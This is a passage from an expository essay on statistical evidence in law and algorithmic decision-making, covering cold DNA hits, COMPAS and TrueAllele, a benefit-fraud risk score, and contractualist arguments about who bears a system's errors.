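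Evidence can be specific to a person but not to the event in question. Di Bello imagines that a dress disappears from a shop that has had only two customers. People like one of them steal on 99 out of 100 unsupervised visits, and people like the other on one in 100. The figures show which customer is more likely to steal, but they apply equally to every visit, so he would not convict.

Di Bello tests the theory on a system that predicts that a man named Mark Ito will rob a particular bank at 4:30 on a given day, and describes how. Similar predictions have been right 99.99999% of the time, and the robbery then happens as described. The evidence is highly specific, but convicting Ito on it still seems wrong to many people. The prediction would have been the same if Ito had stayed at home and someone else had robbed the bank. Di Bello replies that once the robbery has taken place, he sees no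 compelling reason not to convict. His answer is consistent, but it gives up part of the intuition that the theory was meant to explain.

The gatecrasher case is also difficult for Di Bello, because the accusation that the man sat in a particular seat on a particular day without paying is already complete. All that is missing is a reason to think he was one of the 501 who did not pay. Di Bello confines his argument to criminal trials and suggests that civil claims may need less detail.

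### The right to security

Adams argues that the main objection to naked statistics is moral. His argument starts from *security*, which you have when other people avoid wrongfully harming you through care and not luck. A tenant whose landlord never maintains the smoke detectors is insecure even if there is never a fire. Trials can take away a person's money, freedom or life, so the state must guard against harming defendants wrongfully. A court that relies on naked statistics does nothing to check an obvious possibility that the defendant is innocent.

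A probabilist will ask why an 80% statistic violates this right when an 80% reliable witness does not. Adams concedes that his account provides no independent test, since it leaves a community to decide together which risks its members must accept, and the decision can change over time. Massachusetts dismissed more than 24,000 cases after learning that a laboratory technician had worked under the influence of illegal drugs. Adams attributes the dismissals to a view about acceptable risks rather than to any measured rate of error. This describes how societies behave but weakens the account as a criticism of them, because Adams would have little ground to object if a society came to accept verdicts based on market shares.

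Ross also accepts that the public has a right to security, which may count in favour of convicting. Some defendants are companies rather than people, and he doubts that anyone owes a large bus company the kind of respect for individuality that would leave an injured pedestrian without compensation.

### The hard test of a cold DNA hit

In a *cold hit*, police find DNA at a crime scene, search a database and find a match with someone they had no other reason to suspect. *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (Ross, 2021) describes an Irish case, *Wilson v DPP* (2017), with no other evidence against the accused. The expert put the chance that a random unrelated person would share the profile at one in a billion, and the judges held that such evidence can be sufficient. American appeal courts have likewise rejected the argument that a match only places a defendant in a class of suspects.

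In *R v. Lashley* (2000), the English Court of Appeal rejected a DNA match because five or six people in the United Kingdom might have fitted the profile. In *R v. Watters* (2000), the judges allowed an appeal because the evidence did not rule out the defendant's brother, but stressed that they were not allowing it merely because there was no other evidence.

One explanation is that DNA evidence is much more certain than bus ownership, but the numbers are easy to misread. The expert's figure is the chance that an innocent person would match. Mistaking it for the chance that a matching person is innocent is the *prosecutor's fallacy*. The two can differ widely, as they do for the benefits agency, which has a 2% false positive rate even though 52% of its flags are wrong.

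For a cold hit, suppose that *N* people could have left the sample, that each was equally likely to have done so, and that an unrelated person matches with probability *m*. If the true source always matches, then

$$P(\text{source} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,m}$$

If ten million people could be the source and one person in a million has the DNA profile, about ten innocent people would match, and the defendant is only 9% likely to be the source. If one person in a billion has the profile, the probability is 99%, the same as in the versions of the prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack the guard. Ross overstates his case by treating a one-in-a-billion match as a one-in-a-billion chance of innocence. Other facts, such as where the defendant lived, could raise the probability well above 99%, but then the match would no longer be the only evidence. A higher probability alone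 therefore doesn't explain why courts treat DNA differently.

The theories disagree sharply about these cases. Smith admits that his standard would block convictions on a cold hit alone, because a coincidental match needs no special explanation, but he doesn't think this is reason enough to abandon the standard. Moss discusses DNA, but Krauss finds no clear answer in Moss's account about when it would be enough to convict. Adams suggests that society has come to accept the risk of a random match as normal.

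Enoch and Fisher point to a difference in the reasoning. The court infers that the defendant was at the scene because this best explains how a sample matching his profile got there, rather than inferring his guilt from how often people like him commit crimes. Di Bello similarly says that the match is evidence of who left the traces, while the traces show what happened. These are the most convincing answers, and they fit Thomson's theory too, since the culprit's body produced the sample. They also imply that a trace can be individualized evidence even if an expert reports it as a probability, so the important distinction is not between numbers and words.

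### The case for relying on statistics

Probabilists doubt that there are two kinds of evidence. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argued that all evidence, including witness testimony, rests on generalizations. A jury believes Jeanette because people with working eyes usually see colours correctly. The American judge Richard Posner wrote, "All evidence is probabilistic—statistical evidence merely explicitly so." Di Bello accepts that lawyers also rely on generalizations when they question a witness about distance or lighting, but he thinks what the witness reports is separate from how far to trust her.

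Ignoring statistics can also lead a court to misjudge a witness. Suppose that 75% of taxis belong to a red company and the rest to a green one, that the two companies' taxis are equally accident-prone, and that Jeanette, who is right 70% of the time, says a *green* taxi hit her. In 1,000 such accidents, red taxis would cause 750, and she would call 225 of them green. Green taxis would cause 250, and she would call 175 of them green. So she would be right in only 175 of the 400 cases where she says "green", or 44%. A court that believed her and ignored the proportion of red and green taxis would probably blame the wrong company. Most opponents of naked statistics would let the court hear both kinds of evidence, which avoids this mistake. But the outcome would then depend on a statistic that they consider too weak to decide a case by itself.

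Ross argues that rules about individual belief do not carry over to courts, because individuals can hedge. Someone who learns of DNA evidence that makes a new neighbour 99.9999% likely to be a murderer can refuse to let him babysit without deciding whether he is guilty. A court has to give a verdict, and acquitting a guilty person is also a failure. An opponent can reply that the burden of proof already requires the court to find for the defendant when the evidence falls short. But following that rule can still lead the court to acquit a guilty person.

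In 100 bus accidents like the original one, a rule against relying on statistics alone would leave all 100 victims without compensation. A rule that always blames the blue company would compensate everyone but charge the wrong company 20 times. That would be unfair to the blue company, which would pay for every accident while its rivals paid for none. If every company instead paid each victim in proportion to its share of the buses, the victims would receive full compensation and, over time, each company would pay for about as many accidents as it caused.

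In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed plaintiffs who could not identify the maker of the drug that harmed them to recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share. British courts have relied on statistics about exposure and disease in claims by workers whom several employers had negligently exposed to asbestos. No worker could prove which employer's fibres had caused the illness, so requiring individual proof would have protected every employer. Adams can accept these results because the defendants had already acted culpably and the statistics were used only to divide liability among them. In the blue bus case, by contrast, the companies that did not cause the accident may have done nothing wrong.

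In criminal law, Ross's main example is sexual assault by a stranger in a secluded place, where DNA may be the only evidence. Refusing to convict on DNA alone would let many guilty people go free and weaken the law against a crime that already has low conviction rates.

Ross also suggests that people resist statistical evidence because it draws attention to the possibility of error, which a witness's story hides. Keith Niedermeier and colleagues suggested in 1999 that jurors are reluctant because they can easily imagine that the defendant is not at fault. If so, the Wells effect is partly a reaction to how easily the evidence brings error to mind. Ross would still have courts judge each use of statistics on its merits rather than always follow them. He thinks acquitting in the prison yard case would protect public confidence and do little harm, because such cases are rare. And even if women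 committed 99.9% of thefts of games consoles, he would not convict a woman on that figure, because repeated use of such statistics would oppress women.

### Who loses when courts demand individual proof

Courts do not apply a consistent rule. *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.*, a 1979 Michigan case, had facts much like those of *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, but the judges were willing to rely on the company's share of the vehicles. Plaintiffs in employment discrimination cases regularly use statistics about whom an employer hires, and plaintiffs in toxic chemical cases can use higher rates of disease among exposed people. Krauss notes that courts tend to accept such evidence when individual proof is impossible to obtain.

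The US Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After allowing for 39 non-racial factors, the study found that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against him by five votes to four, because he had not proved that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Jurors rarely reveal such a purpose, so he had almost no means of getting the kind of evidence the Court wanted.

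In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who worked for the retailer sued over pay and promotion on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees. Women held about 70% of its hourly jobs but only 33% of its management jobs. The Supreme Court held that the women could not sue together, because thousands of managers had made the decisions separately and the statistics did not show a common reason for them. It did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. It also refused to let a court calculate back pay for the whole group from a sample of cases. Each woman could still sue alone, but few claims would have been worth the expense.

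Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court allowed workers at a meat-processing plant to use average times to show how long they had spent putting on and taking off protective gear. The two decisions may be compatible, because Tyson's workers all did much the same thing, whereas Wal-Mart's managers had each used their own judgement. But McCleskey and the women at Wal-Mart were challenging institutions that had far more information than they did. The demand for individual proof protects the prisoner in the yard from wrongful punishment, but in their cases it protected the institutions.

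## Whether a risk score treats people as individuals

Nora was flagged because of a score that a learning algorithm derived from other claimants' records. The score looks much like the share of blue buses in a city or the number of prisoners who joined an attack. If it is naked statistical evidence, the objections to convicting someone on such evidence may also apply to suspending her payment.

### A reoffending score and a DNA match

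*Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) compares two programs from American criminal cases. COMPAS, the tool at issue in *State v. Loomis*, estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, using up to 137 items from a criminal record and an interview. TrueAllele calculates how strongly a DNA trace points to a suspect. Both programs use statistics to produce probabilities, but the paper argues that only the COMPAS score is naked statistical evidence.

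The argument uses Martin Smith's idea that if we have good evidence for a claim and it turns out to be false, its falsity needs a special explanation. A COMPAS score reflects how often people with similar answers reoffended. If a man with a high score never offends again, nothing needs explaining, because some people in his group never do. Suppose instead that his mother tells the court that for years he has taken harder drugs, become less reliable and had more trouble with the law. If he then stopped offending, that would need an explanation, such as a religious conversion or a steady relationship. Schmidt and colleagues would accept her account as a basis for a severe sentence, but not the score alone. They concede that such testimony can be unreliable. Any forecast she makes also depends on how people like her son usually turn out, and nobody has measured how accurate mothers' forecasts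 are.

In *People v. Chubbs*, police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012 for a 1977 murder, and only DNA connected him to it. The program TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Starting from about 800,000 Black men in California at the time, Schmidt and colleagues calculate odds of about two trillion to one that he was the source. They argue that a court can ask what best explains the match instead of inferring guilt directly from this number. If Chubbs left the DNA, a single chain of events explains the match. If he didn't, another man must have a matching profile, which would be an extreme coincidence.

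They limit this argument to extreme probabilities. They say that if there were a 5% chance that someone else had left the DNA, a false match would be no great coincidence and the evidence would not be individualized. But the same two chains of events are possible in both cases and only their probabilities differ, so a probabilist could reply that the high probability was what mattered.

The number is also open to doubt. The laboratory that first analysed the sample put the chance of a random match at one in 10,000. At that rate, about 80 innocent men among 800,000 possible sources would match, and the chance that Chubbs was the source would be about 1%. TrueAllele's code was a trade secret, which made it hard to investigate why its figure differed from the laboratory's. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury had to decide whether the match was enough to convict him.

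Under Smith's test, Nora's flag resembles the COMPAS score. About half of all flags are wrong, so a mistake in hers would need no special explanation. A payroll record showing more pay than she reported would be different, because her own unreported earnings would have produced it. Individualized evidence can still be poor evidence. HMRC's flight records came from claimants' own journeys, yet most of its investigations did not confirm that the claimant was ineligible.

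### Loans and the need for a justified belief

In *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, Holm (2023) uses a five-step argument to extend the objection from courts to loans, medical examinations and other things that institutions allocate.

1. If an institution should give something to people who have a certain property, that property is what makes them merit it. For a loan, the property might be that the applicant will repay.
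2. The institution must be justified in believing that a person has the property when it decides to give her the thing.
3. Purely statistical evidence cannot justify that belief.
4. An algorithm that supplies only such evidence therefore cannot meet the requirement.
5. So institutions should not allocate things on that evidence alone.

The second step draws on Lara Buchak's work on blame. Suppose someone steals your phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Jake is then about 91% likely to have taken it, but Buchak thinks you should not blame him. You also should not blame him 91% as much as a proven thief, because the right amount of blame depends on what he did and not on how sure you are. Holm thinks allocation works the same way, so an applicant merits a loan because she will repay it, not because people like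 her usually do.

David Enoch and his co-authors object that accuracy matters more than the type of evidence. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on the kind of evidence philosophers approve of or one that convicts fewer innocent people, and they would choose the second. Holm replies that a decision needs more than accuracy to be legitimate. Judging what a person merits requires settling what that person is like, while a bet is enough if the only aim is to maximize correct decisions.

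He accepts that other values can outweigh this requirement. One of his examples is a program that checks diabetics' retinal images for a potentially blinding disease as accurately as human experts do. His argument seems to rule out using the program to decide who sees a specialist, but he finds that conclusion hard to accept. He asks institutions to explain openly why the gain justifies relying on weaker evidence.

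The comparison with blame is the weakest part of the argument, since a bank can turn down an applicant without accusing her of anything. The requirement is also awkward for loans, because a bank that may lend only when it is justified in believing that the applicant will repay could not lend to anyone if it had only statistics. The requirement works better for decisions that impose burdens. An agency that is not justified in believing that it overpaid Nora would have to leave her payment alone.

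### Chiao's case for accuracy

Chiao uses the name "Anodyne Thought" for the idea that accurate verdicts are always worth having. It implies that courts always have some reason to use a program that makes verdicts more accurate, even when other values, such as giving the parties a say, outweigh that reason.

The opposing "Powerful Intuition" rests on the contrast between what is true of people like you and what is true of you. Chiao considers this the best basis for rejecting algorithmic verdicts in principle. Human judges can also be biased or hard to understand, and better programs might avoid those faults, but the intuition would count even against a program that was fair, transparent and accurate.

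To test whether a risk score treats people as individuals, Chiao compares two bail hearings. In the first, a program weighs a defendant's age, sex and alleged crime, and the judge follows its recommendation to detain him. In the second, a judge without a program considers the same facts along with the defendant's demeanour, criminal record, unstable employment and drug problems, and also detains him. The second judge is also generalizing about how people with drug problems or no steady job behave, even though the decision may feel more individual. The most obvious difference is that researchers have tested the program's generalizations, while the judge's come from personal experience.

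Frederick Schauer argues that human judgement also relies on generalizations. *What it means to respect individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) quotes his remark that an apparently individualized analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". This refutes the claim that only algorithms generalize, but some generalizations may still be fairer to use than others.

Chiao also challenges Enoch's test of sensitivity, which a court's belief in a defendant's guilt passes only if the court would not have held it had he been innocent. Evidence can pass that test in one case and still lead to more mistakes overall than statistics would. Chiao proposes *diagnosticity*, which is how well a method tracks the truth over many cases. It is measured the same way as a medical test's accuracy, for example by the false positive rate, and it comes in degrees, whereas a belief is either sensitive or not.

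He applies this to the prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard. The rule "everyone in the yard is guilty" identifies all 99 attackers but also condemns the one innocent prisoner, so its false positive rate within the yard is 100%. If investigators had also suspected the 9,900 people in the surrounding town, the rule would clear all of them, and its false positive rate would fall to 1 in 9,901, or about 0.01%. How well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent therefore depends on whom the investigators had reason to suspect.

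Chiao concedes that a method earns no credit for clearing people who were never really in question. This matters to the innocent prisoner, because the low error rate for the town doesn't distinguish him from the 99 attackers. The remaining options are to convict all 100, which punishes one innocent person, or to acquit them all, which frees 99 guilty ones. Chiao thinks the right choice depends on how bad each mistake is.

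Chiao doubts that a wrongful conviction is worse because it rests on statistics. In his view, the prisoner is wronged because he is innocent, and he would deserve the same damages if a mistaken eyewitness had put him in prison. Chiao also thinks the effect on incentives may be small in many contexts, since people obey the law for moral and social reasons as well as from fear of punishment.

A further argument, from the rule of law, is that courts are supposed to check that the state has the power to act in each case, and a court that relies on statistics establishes only that the state usually has that power in similar cases. Chiao replies that courts must also treat like cases alike, so they have to choose which features make cases alike. In *United States v. Shonubi*, prosecutors estimated how much heroin a man had smuggled on earlier trips from the amounts that other Nigerian couriers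 had carried through the same airport. They could instead have compared him with other smugglers who worked as toll collectors, as he did. An appeals court rejected the estimate, but judges also have to choose which similarities matter whenever they look for precedents. Chiao adds that courts may not be the only protection against arbitrary power. If speed cameras became reliable enough, their accuracy could protect drivers without a judge examining every ticket.

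This is a strong case against banning statistics from court altogether. It gives the benefits agency less support, because under the Anodyne Thought the better procedure is the one that gets more decisions right, and suspending nobody would lead to slightly fewer mistakes than suspending everyone the system flags. To justify the suspensions, the agency would have to argue that missing an overpaid claimant is at least 9% worse than suspending an honest one. Many people would say that suspending an honest claimant is worse.

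### Claims about the past and claims about risk

Sometimes a probability is part of what a party has to prove. When a patient sues a doctor for reducing her chance of survival, for example, survival statistics are relevant. Chiao borrows a distinction from the philosopher Susan Haack between "probably, she did it", which expresses uncertainty about a fact, and "she will probably do it", which is a claim about how likely something is.

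A fraud flag can support either kind of claim, depending on what the agency does with it. If the agency suspends Nora's payment because of the flag, it is treating the score as evidence about the past. If it only asks an official to look at her file, it only needs to show that her file is worth checking before others. It can show this because flagged people are about 24 times as likely as claimants generally to have been overpaid, and flagged people with irregular earnings are still about seven times as likely. The score can therefore justify checking her file even if it doesn't justify suspending her payment.

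Whether a loan refusal treats the applicant as an individual depends on the lender's rule. Holm imagines a bank that wants to lend to the people who will repay, so its refusal implies a claim about one applicant's future. A lender that covers its losses by charging interest may need to know only that few enough people in a group will default. It can learn that from statistics, without having to form a belief about whether a particular applicant will repay.

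A bail score is most clearly a claim about risk, because the court has to decide whether the defendant is unusually likely to flee or commit a crime. The defendant can still object to the score, because his risk depends on the reference class, the group he is compared with, and he may have good reasons to prefer a different one.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that predictions need at least as much individualized evidence as findings about the past. In their view, lengthening a person's sentence because similar people reoffended is as unjust as convicting someone because similar people were guilty. This argument is more convincing for sentencing, where the court is punishing someone, than for bail, where risk is the main question.

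### What the right could require

The *right to be treated as an individual* is a person's claim that others should not judge or burden her merely as a member of a group. People who accept the right disagree about what it requires. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, denies that it is simply a right to a highly personalized decision. An algorithm with hundreds of inputs can produce highly personalized results and still assess someone entirely by how other people behaved.

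According to Liu and Liang, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that you treat someone as an individual if you use all the relevant information reasonably available to you. Under this definition, you may use statistics, which are often relevant, but you may not ignore better evidence that is reasonably available. HMRC would have violated this standard in the rollout, when it suspended payments before checking payroll records it already held. Liu and Liang object that the definition is too rigid, because overlooking even one trivial fact would violate the right to be treated as an individual. They think respect for individuality comes in degrees.

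Benjamin Eidelson bases the right to be treated as an individual on autonomy, a person's ability to direct her own life. As Sabera explains in *Beyond “Fairness”*, Eidelson requires a decision-maker to take account of how someone's past choices have shaped her life and to recognise that she can reflect and choose differently in future. A decision-maker who meets both conditions may use statistics. This account explains why people resent being judged by their sex or birthplace. Liu and Liang reply that it cannot explain what is wrong with prejudging infants, who have not yet made such choices, or with assuming that a man is unattractive because he is Asian.

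Their own account compares the evidence that someone used with the evidence that she neglected. She respects a person's individuality to an appropriate degree if

$$\sum_{e} O(e)\,C(e) \;>\; \sum_{e'} NO(e')\,\frac{I(y)}{C(e')}$$

On the left, *O*(*e*) is how strongly each piece of evidence she used supports her conclusion, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of obtaining it. On the right, *NO*(*e*′) is how strongly each neglected piece would count against the conclusion, *I*(*y*) is the effect on the person, and *C*(*e*′) is the cost of obtaining that piece.

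The right side is large in Nora's case because her payslips would be strong evidence against an overpayment, the agency could check them cheaply, and a suspension would hurt her badly. But the left side has the odd implication that the agency's decision would count as more respectful if the agency paid more for the same evidence.

Liu and Liang also give priority to evidence that is linked to the conclusion by something one can reasonably believe about the person. In their example, 90% of the Buddhists in a population have a disease, but a medical test with 90% reliability indicates that John, a Buddhist, does not have it. They would rely mainly on the test because it reflects a mechanism in John's body, whereas nothing in him explains why the disease is more common among Buddhists.

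This priority can lead to bad decisions. If the test is equally reliable for sick and healthy people, among 1,000 Buddhists it will clear 90 of the 900 who are ill and 90 of the 100 who are well. John's chance of having the disease is therefore 50%. A doctor who mostly ignored the group statistic would send too many sick people home, and John might rather be treated for the disease than be respected in this way.

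### Predictors that people can foresee and avoid

Jorgensen interprets the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law. In her view, some people's lawbreaking does not make it fair to impose extra burdens on others who merely resemble them. She would allow the criminal justice system to use a feature as a predictor only under three conditions.

- *Control*: people can deliberately avoid having the feature.
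- *Transparency*: people can find out that the state uses it, and can criticise that choice.
- *Burdens*: if the predictor imposes unavoidable extra burdens on some people, those same people must receive benefits that outweigh them.

These conditions rule out age, sex and race, which people cannot avoid. They also exclude neighbourhood, income, education and previous contact with the police, because using these would further burden people whom society has already treated unjustly. Few strong predictors of street crime remain. In research that Jorgensen cites, a rule that used only date of birth and number of past convictions predicted rearrest better than COMPAS, but even this rule depends on age.

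Agencies often say that publishing their predictors would help wrongdoers avoid detection, and the DWP gives this reason for removing details from its public record. Jorgensen replies that this happens only if people can easily change the predictor without changing the behaviour it stands for. If Nora's agency announced that late payslips raise a claimant's score, more people would report on time and overpayments would fall. Secrecy is useful mainly for predictors that are only loosely connected with wrongdoing, and these are the hardest to justify to an honest person who has them.

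Jorgensen thinks predictive tools may be acceptable for white-collar crime and financial fraud. One such offence can have many victims, and the suspects are usually well off enough that extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance. Benefit fraud is also financial, but the second reason does not apply to people who depend on the payment the agency might suspend.

The four accounts can be compared on two features of Nora's record: her age, which she did not choose, and her house move in March, which she chose and reported to the agency.

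| Account of the right | Her age | Her move |
|---|---|---|
| Lippert-Rasmussen: use all relevant information | Allowed if the agency also considers her payslips | Allowed on the same condition |
| Eidelson: respect autonomy | Cannot stand in for evidence of her choices | Allowed if it reveals something relevant about her choices |
| Liu and Liang: give priority to individualized evidence | Low priority, unless age itself affects the award | Higher priority, because a new rent can make an old award wrong |
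| Jorgensen: let people foresee and avoid predictors | Excluded | Probably excluded |

Nora's move meets Jorgensen's control condition in principle, but Jorgensen also accepts the legal scholar Barbara Underwood's warning that even a predictor people control can threaten their autonomy if it concerns private behaviour. Nora should not have to stay in her old flat to avoid suspicion. A history of late payslips would be a better predictor on all four accounts. Nora has no such history, so an agency that relied on it would have less reason to flag her.

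### Whether any prediction respects the person

Sabera thinks Jorgensen's conditions allow too much. Sabera interprets the right through *negative retributivism*, the view that the state may punish only guilty people, and only as much as their acts deserve. On this view, if a court lengthens a sentence because of a forecast, it punishes the person for something she has not done, and choosing better predictors cannot change that.

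Sabera also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate what people control from what they do not. The COMPAS questionnaire covers how often people feel discouraged and who their friends are. Both depend heavily on where people grew up, even though people may seem to control them.

Sabera also objects that using predictions for fraud but not for violent crime would treat less serious offenders more harshly. This is a good objection to longer sentences for fraud, but a weaker one to extra scrutiny, which an authority may direct wherever it is most useful without implying anything about how serious the crime is.

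Sabera would still permit detention in rare cases where a person's own acts, such as preparing an armed robbery, show that they are a grave danger. Governments could also use algorithms to study the causes of crime and design policies against it. The theory applies less clearly to Nora, since the agency can reply that a suspension during an investigation is not a punishment.

In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) examines how predictions change the law's picture of a person. Modern criminal law generally assumes that people form their own intentions, can act on them and have an open future. But a prediction depends on other people's data, so the person it describes often cannot change it through her own conduct. She may then gain nothing by obeying the law, like the rodeo spectator whose ticket cannot protect him.

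A prediction can also limit what someone can achieve. During the coronavirus pandemic, an algorithm predicted British pupils' exam grades partly from their schools' past results, so a strong pupil at a school with poor results could not receive a higher grade than earlier pupils there had achieved. Geddes also cites a study in which risk scores led judges to treat poverty as a sign of danger rather than a reason for leniency. Poverty made a prison sentence less likely when judges did not have the scores, but when they did, the likelihood was 61.2% for relatively poor defendants and 44.4% for relatively affluent ones.

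Schauer's point about human generalization applies here too, and Geddes accepts that a judge's imagination may be as narrow as an algorithm's. An affluent judge may find it hard to picture a better future for a poor neighbourhood. But she argues that people can at least depart from past patterns, while a model cannot go beyond the data its developers gave it. That is an advantage, but it helps Nora only if an official reads her payslips and has the power to act on them.

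Geddes thinks the traditional picture exaggerates people's independence and hides the social causes of crime, so she does not want to restore it unchanged. She would have the law pay more attention to the relationships that shape people's choices. For Nora, those would include her relationship with her employer, who sets her shifts. The score treats her irregular earnings as a fact about her, although she may have little control over them.

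## Whether low average error justifies a decision to the person it harms

Suppose the agency concedes that its score does not assess Nora as an individual. It can still tell her that the system was a good bet for her before anyone knew whom it would flag. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Statistical rules make fewer errors than expert judgement.
2. Everyone therefore faces a lower risk of a wrongful decision under a statistical rule than under experts.
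3. Each person therefore had reason to accept the rule beforehand.
4. A person whom the rule then wrongly harms therefore has no complaint.

The Anodyne Thought gives the agency a reason to want accuracy, but this argument would give Nora a reason to accept her loss.

### Statistical rules against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) that formulas predict human behaviour at least as well as experts do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence back to a 1928 parole study. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner a 0 or a 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, and added up the points. He compared this rule with two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. Predictions that a man would succeed on parole were right 86% of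 the time for the rule, and 85% and 80% for the two psychiatrists. Predictions that he would fail were right 51% of the time for the rule, and 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The rule beat the better psychiatrist by one point on the first measure and tied on the second, but the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in hard cases, while the rule had to classify everybody.

Later studies mostly found the same. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled research on health and behaviour and found formal methods about 10% more accurate on average. The formal method was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest, neither was clearly better. So statistical rules are seldom worse than experts and often better, but an agency can't assume that its system makes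 fewer errors than its staff without measuring both.

Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers, and he assumed that the expert and the formula combine the same data. His claim therefore does not cover an official who can phone Nora and ask for her payslips.

### How scoring on average favours the formula

Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. Put all the people with the same record *x* into one group. Let *n*ₓ be the size of the group, *N* the total number of people, and *q*ₓ the share of the group who have the property, such as an overpayment. *S*(*p*, *y*) is the penalty for predicting *p* when the truth is *y*. Anyone who relies only on the record has to make the same prediction *p*(*x*) for the whole group, so the average penalty is

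$$\sum_{x}\frac{n_x}{N}\Big\{q_x\,S(p(x),1)+(1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big\}$$

The best prediction for each group minimizes the expression in braces. It depends only on the group's rate and the chosen penalty, not on anything else about any member. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

A different penalty changes the decisions, but they still depend on group rates. If the agency counts suspending an honest person as ten times as bad as missing an overpaid one, it should suspend only groups in which more than 10/11, or 91%, are overpaid. Among flagged claimants, 65% of those with regular earnings and 14% of those with irregular earnings are overpaid, so the agency would suspend neither group, and Nora would keep her money only because of the rate in hers.

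Meehl accepted that experts notice things a formula misses. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl answered that we should count how often experts are right when they say a case is different, and ignore them if they do worse than the formula. This is a fair test of hunches but a weaker reason to ignore documents, because an official who compares Nora's payslips with her award is checking the fact itself.

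The experts' worse performance is still a substantive finding despite Recht's proof. The proof describes the best rule in hindsight, but a real agency has to estimate the rates from old cases, and Recht notes that rules based on such estimates lose accuracy as the population changes. Experts could in principle have learned the same rates from experience, but the studies found that they often had not. A lower average error also matters to individuals because it means fewer people in Nora's position, though the average does not show who those people are.

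### Who gains when the system replaces caseworkers

Suppose that before the agency bought its system, caseworkers found the same 1,800 overpaid claimants but wrongly penalized 3,000 honest ones, and that these mistakes fell at random.

| Honest claimants | Number | Wrongly penalized by caseworkers | Wrongly penalized by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular earnings | 88,200 | 2,700 (3.1%) | 882 (1%) |
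| Irregular earnings | 9,800 | 300 (3.1%) | 1,078 (11%) |
| Everyone | 98,000 | 3,000 (3.1%) | 1,960 (2%) |

The system wrongly penalizes 1,040 fewer honest people overall than the caseworkers did, but 778 more people with irregular earnings. Nora's risk of being wrongly penalized has more than tripled. Fewer errors overall therefore do not imply a lower risk for everyone, however good the evidence for statistical rules is.

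A defender could ask Nora to set aside what she knows about herself. If she did not know how she earned her living, the system would cut her risk from 3.1% to 2%. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, points out that when people choose without knowing who they are, as the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi imagined, what is best for each person is also what is best in total. The agency would then be justifying the average to Nora by appealing to the average itself.

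People change jobs, so a justification could also consider a claimant's risk of error over many years. A claimant who expects irregular earnings less than about a fifth of the time faces a lower risk over those years under the system than under caseworkers. This is a good answer for someone between permanent jobs, but it does not help a person who has always worked shifts.

Changing the system is the more promising repair. With separate thresholds that hold the false positive rate at 2% in both earnings groups, every honest claimant would face a lower risk than the caseworkers' 3.1%, judging by earnings alone, though a smaller group that nobody has examined might still be worse off. Real caseworkers' errors may also be unevenly distributed. If they had wrongly penalized 15% of honest shift workers, even the unadjusted system would be an improvement for Nora, so the agency needs to know how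 its staff's errors were distributed as well as how many there were.

### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

The argument that people have reason to accept a decision procedure because it lowers their risk draws on *contractualism*, the moral theory T. M. Scanlon developed. It holds that an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and many small objections cannot be added together to outweigh one large one. Contractualists disagree about whether to measure an objection by a person's prospects before the outcome is known (*ex ante*) or by what actually happens to someone (*ex post*).

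Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safe one 8. Someone who cared about only one child would choose the risky vaccine for that child, and the same reasoning applies to every child. About 1,000 will die, but the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for its child on the evidence they had.

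The agency could say something similar to Nora if it held everyone's risk at 2%, but it can't say this about the system it runs. Compared with the caseworkers, that system adds about 8 percentage points to her risk and takes about 2 points off the risk of someone with regular earnings. Her objection to the system is stronger than any one of those earners' objections to keeping the caseworkers, and under the ex ante view the agency can't add their objections together. So this rule fails under the theory that best supports accepting a rule beforehand. Frick does concede that very large numbers must sometimes count, on grounds outside contractualism. The agency could appeal to the 1,040 people the system spares, but that would mean abandoning the claim that Nora herself had reason to agree.

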